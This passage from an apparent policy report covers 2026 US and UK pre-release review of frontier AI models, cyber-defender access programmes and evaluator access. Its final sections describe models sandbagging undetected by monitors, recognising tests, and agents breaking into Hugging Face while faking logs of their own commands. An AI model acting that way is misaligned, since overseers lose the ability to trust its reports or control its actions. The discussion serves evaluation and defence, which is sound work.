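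Secrecy also favours large companies. A developer that officials did not brief has to decide whether to opt in to rules it cannot read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. According to the Semafor column, sources told Politico that the review would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. The exemption is a sensible use of limited staff time, but attackers can use the exempt models too. At best, the review can warn operators about abilities that cheaper models may have later.

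### The British route and the US-first request

UK AISI, founded in 2023, tests models before release when developers voluntarily give it early access. Some of the results become public, such as the cyber-range results in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that it can test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". He said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1.

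Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies" (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). The stated aim was to secure American systems before foreign partners got the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

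Politico described a request to wait, but some coverage presented it as a ban. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises the reports as meaning that the institute will not get to test the new models. Astra is an example of a model that both countries could test before its release, since Altman says OpenAI also submitted it to the US review.

A delay can still amount to a refusal if the developer never offers the model abroad. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". If the US government first spends up to 30 days with a model and then helps choose who gets it next, it may have a say in whether a foreign institute gets access. If a British institute were left out, British power and water companies could face attackers with a stolen or copied model that their own government had never examined.

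The British government said the institute continues to work closely with the US government and with both companies. The institute depends largely on this cooperation because it has no power to require developers to hand over a model. Its strongest argument for access is probably the quality of its testing. Business Standard describes it as the best-funded government AI body in the world, and a developer that wants to find its model's flaws before launch has good reason to use it, but the institute also has to persuade the US government.

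Late British testing is also a loss for American readers, because the British institute has become one of the few government sources of public evidence about these models. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and the US testing centre has stopped publishing.

### CAISSI without a director or publications

In April, before the order, the US centre's new director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, left after four days; he was reportedly pushed out. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned a few months later. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, found that the centre still had no permanent director and that the head of NIST was filling in. By then the centre had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

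The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The British institute does not have more frontier developers to deal with, and the largest developers are American.

The centre apparently stopped publishing reports in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, said that the centre would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies, but that its ability to share findings with the public was in doubt. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Meanwhile, OpenAI was calling for more money and support for the centre, which suggests that at least one company it tests did not consider it a burden.

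Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to tell because they can no longer compare the centre's findings with companies' system cards.

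Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. For cyber risk, a fairly good answer is that a government team can draw on secret intelligence and can warn operators whatever the developer decides about release. But this is true of the NSA as well as CAISSI. CAISSI's particular advantage was that it could both test in classified settings and publish. Without publications, it adds less to what the NSA already offers.

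Congress could rebuild the centre by law. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would give it a statutory basis and authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). A separate June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the centre's director set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers. A statute would make it harder for a White House to reshape the centre informally, but would not by itself oblige companies to hand over their models.

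### Voluntary or mandatory review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants to make government review before release compulsory. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), issued the day Trump signed the order, he called the order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth". He acknowledged that Anthropic had worked with the government over Mythos, but argued that the country cannot count on every developer to do the same.

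He announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and formally introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, or before deploying it after substantial changes. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government failed to finish the review in time.

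That last provision protects developers from an agency that blocks a model by doing nothing. But an understaffed agency would let models through by default, most likely those that take longest to assess. A model that can carry out long attacks on unfamiliar industrial equipment would probably be among them, since testing it requires hardware and specialists that are hard to assemble in 60 days. Officials nearing the deadline might also issue hasty recommendations to avoid losing their say. The provision is reasonable if Congress also pays for enough testers.

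In June, Gottheimer wanted developers to share dangerous models with "relevant critical infrastructure entities" before public release. MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions access for the NSA but not for infrastructure operators. By contrast, the order includes a stage for trusted partners, though participation is voluntary. A compulsory review that ended with recommendations to the developer might improve the model's safeguards but leave flaws in a utility's own systems unrepaired.

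Supporters of voluntary review are concerned first with speed. Trump said he pulled the May draft because he did not want the government to slow innovation, and his administration regards AI as a race against China. Frontier models also change faster than regulations, so a fixed legal threshold could soon cover too many models or miss the important ones. Engineers may also talk more freely about a model's weaknesses to an agency that cannot use what they say to block a launch. The voluntary approach has produced results, including agreements with five major developers and government tests of Astra before its release.

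Opponents reply that a company can leave a voluntary scheme when its model is most dangerous and a delay would cost it most. There is little public evidence that a major American developer has refused a US review, but a refusal might not become public because nobody has to disclose who takes part.

A better argument for legislation is that the present system is not really voluntary. The government has already blocked one company's models and asked another to limit a launch, both without published criteria or a fixed deadline. A law would bind officials as well as developers. Under Gottheimer's bill, Anthropic would at least have known how long the government could keep Mythos 5 off the market. According to Cooksey's analysis for BGR, the industry generally fears that voluntary review will become mandatory, but a company in Anthropic's position might have preferred a written rule.

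Gottheimer also argues that private evaluators cannot take the government's place because they lack the capacity and the clearances. The Great American AI Act would rely on them more. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, the draft would require developers to publish a risk assessment by the time they release each new frontier model, and it provides for audits by independent verification organisations. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would give the public more information than either the order or Gottheimer's bill, but it would not guarantee a government team access to the model before launch. For threats that only classified intelligence reveals, the NSA's access under Gottheimer's bill would be more useful.

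Neither proposal is close to becoming law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, a podcast host who favours binding rules, says the November elections gave Democrats at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, because concern about AI is bipartisan. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he thinks would be hard to get now. Gottheimer's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so he would have to reintroduce it.

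## Early access for infrastructure operators and their suppliers

Government reviewers can warn that a model is dangerous, but only a water plant's operator and its suppliers can repair the plant's software. Executive Order 14409 lets a developer and the government choose trusted partners for this work. Developers had started such work before the order. Two months before Trump signed it, Anthropic was letting companies use an unreleased model to search their own software for flaws.

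Developers run early access in similar ways. They invite organisations or take applications, check who they are, and give approved staff a model with some safeguards relaxed, because a filter that stops a criminal from attacking a server also stops the server's owner from testing it. The staff point the model at source code or a copy of a working system, and it returns suspected flaws, sometimes with an exploit, which is code that proves a flaw is real by using it to break in. Engineers then have to confirm each flaw, write a patch and install it on every machine that runs the software. A software company may do most of this itself, but for a power station, the controller's manufacturer usually writes the patch and the utility installs it, so giving the model to only one of them may achieve little.

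### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its programme on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. These partners and over 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software got access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said it did not plan to make generally available. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks.

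Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits to cover "substantial usage" during the preview. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, since companies depend on free software that volunteers maintain. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

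Anthropic justified the programme by citing flaws the model had already found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account. The maintainers had patched the flaws before Anthropic described them.

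On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group underrepresented power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Many of the new members were vendors whose code other organisations rely on.

Anthropic said it chose partners by how much harm an attack could do. It said a successful attack on any partner's code "could be catastrophic", and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not explain how it made these estimates. Very few utilities serve that many people, so the figure favours suppliers whose products run in many places. That is a reasonable way to use scarce access, because one repair by the maker of a pump controller can protect every utility that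 uses it. But the number of people affected is a poor measure of how badly each is harmed. A week without water in one city could do more harm than a brief outage of an office program with 100 million users.

New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model. The June announcement did not list these, but Anthropic published conditions in October, when it moved Glasswing members into the top tier of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An organisation in that tier may have up to 25 approved users. It must attest that it has phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices with malware protection, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks. Anthropic and the US government review each application together. These precautions are sensible for a tool that can be used to break into power grids, but they exclude organisations with weak security,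 which may need the most help.

### What the first partners found

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, about six weeks after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades. Most had found hundreds each. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic for other companies, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

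The 10,000 figure is Anthropic's own total of its partners' findings. Anthropic reasonably withheld the list because attackers could use it, but it also did not explain who had graded the severity or whether anyone outside the partner companies had checked. Some of the supporting evidence came from outside Anthropic. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Repair counts are only a rough measure of a model, but Mozilla did have to decide that each flaw was worth fixing.

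Anthropic gave more detail about a separate project in which it used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source programs. The scan turned up 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms then checked some of these, and Anthropic checked a small number itself. The following figures all come from Anthropic and cover only flaws rated high or critical.

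| Stage | Flaws | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 6,202 | Mythos Preview |
| Checked | 1,752 | Outside firms, a few by Anthropic |
| Found to be real | 1,587 | The same reviewers |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | The same reviewers |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | Reviewers, maintainers or Claude |
| Patched | 75 | Anthropic, from public advisories and its own scans |

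About 91% of the checked flaws were real, a high rate for automated bug-hunting, but only 62% of the checked flaws deserved the severity rating the model gave them. If partners relied on the model's own ratings, the total of 10,000 could be too high by a similar proportion. Anthropic used the same 62% to estimate that its open-source scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That assumes the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones, which might not be true if reviewers started with the most convincing reports.

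### Why repair became the bottleneck

By Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. The figure was low partly because software researchers conventionally give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and much of that period remained. Anthropic also thought it was missing some repairs, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. But it conceded that the low number also reflected "a genuine problem".

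A person has to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, check that no fix already exists and write a report that the maintainer can act on. The maintainer then has to design a patch that fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from other people. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Others asked for reports without waiting for outside review, and Anthropic sent them 1,129 unchecked ones. Anthropic still had another 827 confirmed flaws to report.

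Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out slow ones still in progress and will rise as maintainers finish them.

Organisations with paid engineers and control of their own code did better. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks through Claude Security. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies repairing their own software without having to go through volunteers. Suppliers of infrastructure equipment are in a similar position when the flaw is in code they wrote, though much of their equipment also contains open-source components.

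After a supplier finishes a patch, the utility still has to install it. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times its usual number of patches, and Microsoft expected its own patch counts to keep growing. Anthropic presents this as progress, which it is for a company that can update its laptops overnight, but a plant operator has to wait for the next planned shutdown. In the meantime, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find out what changed. Faster patching by suppliers could therefore leave slow operators more exposed than before, at least for a time.

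Anthropic advises network defenders to shorten patch testing and to use protections that do not depend on any single patch, such as safer default settings, multi-factor logins and comprehensive logs. Those protections are more useful to a plant than faster patch testing.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's scheme instead verified users and varied the safeguards accordingly. It had three levels when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils "Daybreak"*. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with more precise safeguards that allowed tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Only the third group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for simulated attacks. OpenAI initially limited that version to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, according to the website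 Claw Times.

In August, OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers of a wider programme called Daybreak, with Trusted Access for Cyber as its system of rules and approvals (TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the outer filters that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI has trained specifically for security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that frontier models had frequently refused many defenders' requests.

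OpenAI measured the difference with its own set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual filters and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, 95.0%. Removing the filters made hardly any difference because Sol is also trained to refuse such requests. A utility in the Blue tier can use Sol to review its code and check its patches, but Sol will seldom demonstrate how an intruder could combine three minor flaws to take over a server. Such a demonstration can be the best way to decide which flaw to fix first.

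In another of OpenAI's tests, however, the specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored below Sol at finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes this to its sometimes shorter and less detailed reports, which are a drawback when maintainers have little time to work out what a report means.

Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use, restricts them to approved purposes and requires legal attestations. Since September it has also required individual account holders to log in with a hardware security key, so a stolen password alone does not give access.

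GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that it went first to a small group of Daybreak Red customers, with the rest due to get access over several weeks. OpenAI also widened early testing of GPT-6 Astra for defensive work through Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI, researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were previously unknown. These figures do not show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

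### The case for each approach

Anthropic said it kept the group small because nobody yet knew how to release such a model safely. In May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It expected other developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and wanted the organisations with the most widely used software to get ahead of attackers before then. Anthropic did not think access should stay narrow permanently, and in June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools.

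OpenAI argued that limiting access to a small group leaves out too many people who need protection. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN that the company did not want to be among the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools", as Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*. She said that access should not be reserved for the biggest companies. OpenAI opened its programme to vetted government bodies at every level, down to local offices, which could include a city's water department.

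OpenAI's position is more attractive to small operators, but it depends on checks that can reliably tell defenders from impostors, and on approved users keeping their accounts secure. Anthropic's position depends on its ability to judge which organisations matter most. The contrast in Baker's statement is also smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI still decides whom to approve. Neither company's announcements give the number of approved accounts that have been misused, which would be one of the best indicators of whether admitting more users is safe.

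By the autumn the two schemes looked similar. Anthropic's October programme has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, includes Mythos models and is open to individuals as well as organisations. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The middle tier is for teams that simulate attacks, and the top tier is for authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators and that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier. Google also has a scheme, the Fairwind Program, which Shao says gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

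Commercial motives may have helped bring this about. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to win more business customers, and all three companies are competing for them. Competition probably gets the tools to defenders sooner, but it also gives each company a reason to avoid having the strictest checks.

### Who gets in

In spring 2026, suppliers of operational technology were frustrated that Anthropic had overlooked them, according to four people familiar with private discussions who spoke to Nextgov/FCW for *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout*. The first Glasswing partners were mostly technology and finance companies, while Iranian-backed hackers had recently disrupted industrial controllers in several American sectors. One of the four said that the people who chose the partners "weren't thinking in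 those terms". American Water, one of the country's largest water utilities, met the Office of the National Cyber Director to discuss Mythos and related threats.

The complaint was substantially right, although all four sources were anonymous and people who want access have reason to complain loudly. Anthropic itself later described water and power as poorly represented in the first group. One defence of the original choice is that plants also run ordinary operating systems and network equipment, so a repair to Linux or a Cisco router can eventually protect a pumping station. But those repairs don't fix flaws in a controller's own software, and only its maker is likely to have the source code needed for a thorough search.

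The June expansion addressed part of the complaint. Two of Nextgov/FCW's sources had said in May that applications from OT firms were already in progress. Anthropic did not name the new members in its June announcement, so outsiders could not tell whether they included the suppliers of the most widely used controllers. A utility could not learn from the announcement whether anyone had searched the equipment it owned for vulnerabilities.

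Vaibhav Garg, who runs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, wants a different way of choosing who gets early access. At a panel on 3 June, he called for "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026). He compared it with how the industry learned in the 1990s to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws, and warned that private decisions could miss organisations that critical infrastructure depends on. The experience of the OT suppliers is a fair example of that problem. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for this work.

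A public process would take time, and attackers' tools would improve in the meantime. Thieves could also use a published list of members to find places that hold a powerful model and a collection of unfixed flaws. Publishing the criteria and the number of members from each sector, rather than their names, would avoid most of the risk of theft.

Members can also lose their access. When the White House barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, Anthropic paused both models for all users. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes how this frustrated security and technology companies. Operators that plan their repairs around one company's model need another way to finish them, especially if those operators are outside the United States.

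### Time and staff to use the findings

Amy Robertson, an engineer at the defence contractor MITRE, told the same panel that 30 days "may be enough to identify some of the worst problems" but would not give defenders time to respond properly. The panel misread the order's 30-day limit, which applies only to the government's own early access, but Robertson's point holds for any head start of about a month.

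Anthropic's results support her, since its average of two weeks for a patch leaves out the time reviewers need to confirm the flaw and operators need to install the patch. A month could still be useful if the operator spends it on measures that need no patch, such as disconnecting a vulnerable device from the internet. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that organisations should think about where to start before they get access. For a water utility, that would mean listing its equipment and working out which devices it could isolate without interrupting supply.

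Garg pointed out that an organisation must be able to run the model, check its findings, rank the repairs and install them at scale. Many small utilities have nobody to do this work. Philip Stupak, a former White House cyber official, said at an October conference that small water utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several jobs and rely heavily on contractors (MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026)). He said the United States has about 100,000 water districts.

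Developers have responded by giving such organisations the model's results without direct access to the model. In August, Anthropic began working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside the tools that hospitals and utilities already use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer might receive a suggested patch or an alert but could not ask the model to write an attack. This makes misuse harder and lets Anthropic reach organisations it could not vet individually. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software, and patching live flaws is one of the priorities.

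OpenAI's partner programme works in a similar way. Consultancies and security companies use its models on a customer's behalf, and the customer does not get access to the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) acknowledges that "a vulnerability report does not protect an organization", and OpenAI expects the partners to help with repairs. The named partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco, but no company that, like Dragos, works mainly on industrial systems. A small utility would also have to pay for the service.

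Texas is trying a free program for water utilities called Project Watershed 250, which the governor and the National Cyber Director launched on 31 August. Participating utilities can get security assessments, help with repairs and defensive tools, so small systems without staff for this work can use the program's.

Some of the work has little to do with AI. Securin, a security company, examined 236 suppliers of water equipment and found that 42% of the flaws it identified had no fix, according to TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'*. In July 2026, attackers took control of equipment at more than 30 Minnesota water systems within two days by reaching controllers exposed to the internet, without using conventional software flaws. Securin still found 791 controllers of one Rockwell model online on 17 November. Securin sells help finding such weaknesses, so it benefits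 from alarming figures, but others can easily check for exposed controllers.

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), by the industrial security consultant Patrick Miller, argues that operators who cannot patch within three days should concentrate on reducing their internet exposure, because that is the only work whose timing they control. For a utility with two technicians, this is better advice than to scan code. An expensive model may find a subtle flaw in a controller, but finding it helps the utility very little if the controller is online with its default password.

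### The Treasury-led clearinghouse

If customers of several AI developers scan the same software, its maintainers may receive many reports of the same flaw. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury Secretary to set up a clearinghouse to prevent this and coordinate repairs, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA (Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*). The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no figures.

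*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes how Gold Eagle works. AI developers and infrastructure companies can voluntarily submit flaws their models have found. Gold Eagle checks the reports, removes duplicates and decides which need attention first. It then passes them to suppliers through VINCE, a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already uses. Gold Eagle is also meant to coordinate scanning, so that companies do not each spend money searching the same program, and to give operators information about repairs faster.

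Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that the administration had not explained which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown, though they expected the initiative to help organisations set priorities. Their assessment is probably about right. Removing duplicates saves maintainers time, and a ranked list helps a utility that can install only a few patches at each shutdown. But someone still has to write the patches, and Gold Eagle was set up with existing government resources.

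Gold Eagle also needs companies to hand over information that could ruin them if the wrong people got it. Its success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. Banks are particularly worried because the Treasury had promised to keep their scan results private and away from regulators, while Gold Eagle exists to share findings across the government. In American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, said the biggest risk was sharing flaws without knowing who would see them or how they might use the information.

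Legal protection for companies that share information was also uncertain. A 2015 law shields them from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they exchange information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Wiley Rein advised companies to check whether the law covered Gold Eagle and, if necessary, to look for protection in the terms of participation. A utility's lawyers could reasonably tell it to wait for a clear answer before reporting a vulnerability in its treatment plant that nobody can patch until spring.

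## What evaluators are allowed to see and use

Two teams could test the same unreleased model for a week and easily disagree about how dangerous it is if they had different access. One team might only be able to type requests and read the answers, while the other could also turn off the safeguards, read the model's reasoning and question the engineers who trained it.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

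In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort access into three levels. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after consulting 39 experts, including staff of AI developers and evaluators. Google supported the project. It covers only private evaluators and only models whose weights are secret.

An evaluator with black-box access can send the model requests and see its outputs, but gets only basic documentation. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each word fragment it produced. The evaluator may also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), and can read more about how the developer trained and tested it. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the architecture, the training data and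 the developer's own findings.

These labels mostly describe how far into the model an evaluator can look. They do not specify which checkpoint the evaluator has, whether the safeguards are on, how much computing power is available or how long the test lasts. A team with black-box access to a model without safeguards may learn more about its hacking ability in a month than a team with the weights could in two days. The EU's code of practice comes closer to covering all this with its commitment to give evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but it does not define "sufficient". Asking about each setting separately is more useful.

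### Why a refusal needs two tests

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a simulated water utility, starting in the office network and ending at the server that controls the pumps. The model refuses. The evaluator then tries tactics a criminal might use, such as rewording the request, splitting it into innocent-looking steps, or posing as the utility's security team, but the model still refuses.

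The test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user would get from the model and how well the safeguards held against one team for a limited time. It doesn't show whether the model could carry out the attack without them. So the developer supplies a version without safeguards, such as Anthropic's "helpful-only" models, and the evaluator repeats the task. If this version reaches the utility's pumps in three of ten attempts, the safeguards are holding back a dangerous ability. If it fails even with good tools and many attempts, the safeguards were preventing little harm to the utility.

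If evaluators test a model only with its safeguards on, the developer won't know how much depends on them, which matters because someone may later find a jailbreak, steal the weights or take over the account of a defender given relaxed safeguards. Testing only without safeguards would not show whether the model is safe to sell, since a very capable model with strong safeguards may give ordinary criminals little help.

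"Safeguards off" can also mean several things. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI gives approved defenders has no outer filters but still refuses most attack requests, so an evaluator who mistook it for a version without safeguards would badly underestimate what Sol can do. The defenders' version needs its own test, because anyone who stole a defender's login would get it.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that tests of whether safeguards can be defeated use realistic safeguards. It is more guarded about testing a version with limited safety training, which it says "may potentially be helpful" for measuring underlying ability. That recommendation is too weak for hacking. The forum observes that safety training often changes a model only superficially and leaves harmful abilities within reach, which is a good reason to measure those abilities directly.

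### Reasoning, fine-tuning and weights

Even a model without safeguards may fail for reasons the score does not show. It may lack information about the pump controller's protocol, or one of its tools may have crashed. It may also have identified the exercise as a test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator who can read all of it is more likely to tell these cases apart. Without it, the evaluator could mistake a broken tool for a lack of skill.

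Evaluators cannot rely on the reasoning alone, though. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform, can do so in ways that escape even monitors designed to detect sandbagging. They also report that the rate at which an older OpenAI model, o3, mentioned being in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during training. A model may still recognize a test after it stops mentioning it.

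Fine-tuning lets an evaluator test what someone could turn the model into. A hostile group with a copy of the weights would probably try to train away the refusals, and might also train the model on examples of attacks on industrial equipment. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning efficiently undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2. An evaluator who cannot fine-tune can test only the model as the developer delivered it. That may be enough for a model that stays on the developer's servers and that customers cannot retrain, but not for one whose weights the developer plans to publish.

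An evaluator with the weights can also study the calculations inside the model, for example to look for signs that it recognises a test even when its output doesn't show this. The evaluator can also be sure that the provider didn't swap in another model halfway through. Stephen Casper and other researchers, cited by Hurel and colleagues, argue that black-box testers can misread why a model produced an output. But to find out whether a model can break into a utility, an evaluator mostly needs to watch it try, which doesn't require the weights. Charnock and colleagues, who want much more access for evaluators in general, say that tests of a finished model before release typically require only the ability to run it.

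### Logs, staff, computing power and time

Logs show what the model did at each step of an attack. At Monterrey, a log would have shown Claude picking out the industrial gateway, while a simple score would have recorded only a failed password attack. Without logs from the safeguards, an evaluator also cannot tell whether the developer's monitoring missed an attack or flagged it and nobody responded.

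Logs can be incomplete or false. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Agents had also learned to fake the record of their own commands, which affected about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The investigators could not query the model involved, so they could not run it again under different conditions.

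Talking to the developer's staff helps an evaluator find out whether an odd result comes from the model or from the test setup. In the same investigation, the evaluators asked how OpenAI had put its datasets together, and requested a fuller set of transcripts after seeing the limits of the first. Engineers may also know about undocumented weaknesses. An evaluator who sees only documents will learn how the safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

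An evaluator's computing budget limits how rare a success it can detect. If a model completes an attack in 2% of attempts, there is an 82% chance that ten independent attempts will all fail. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to about 13%. An attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts may therefore succeed with a model that looked harmless in a small test. Analysing the results also costs money. METR and Redwood's AI-assisted analysis used roughly $400,000 in model credits.

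Extra time lets the evaluator repair faulty tools, rerun tests, and investigate unexpected results. A fixed deadline discourages such investigation. METR and Redwood had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six. If a report omits both the length of the test and the number of attempts, readers cannot tell whether the model failed because it lacks the ability or because the evaluator ran out of time.

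### When the model changes after the test

Suppose an evaluator finds, three weeks before launch, that a checkpoint cannot reach the pumps. The developer then trains the model further, adjusts a filter and gives the model a tool for running code. The result still holds for the checkpoint the evaluator tested, but the developer will release a different system.

How much of a test result still holds depends on what the developer has changed since the test. If only an outer filter changed, the result with safeguards off still holds because the underlying model is the same, but the evaluator needs to repeat the test with safeguards on. If the weights changed, both results are in doubt. A new tool can also make a model more dangerous without changing its weights, because a model that can run its own code can correct a failed attack and try again.

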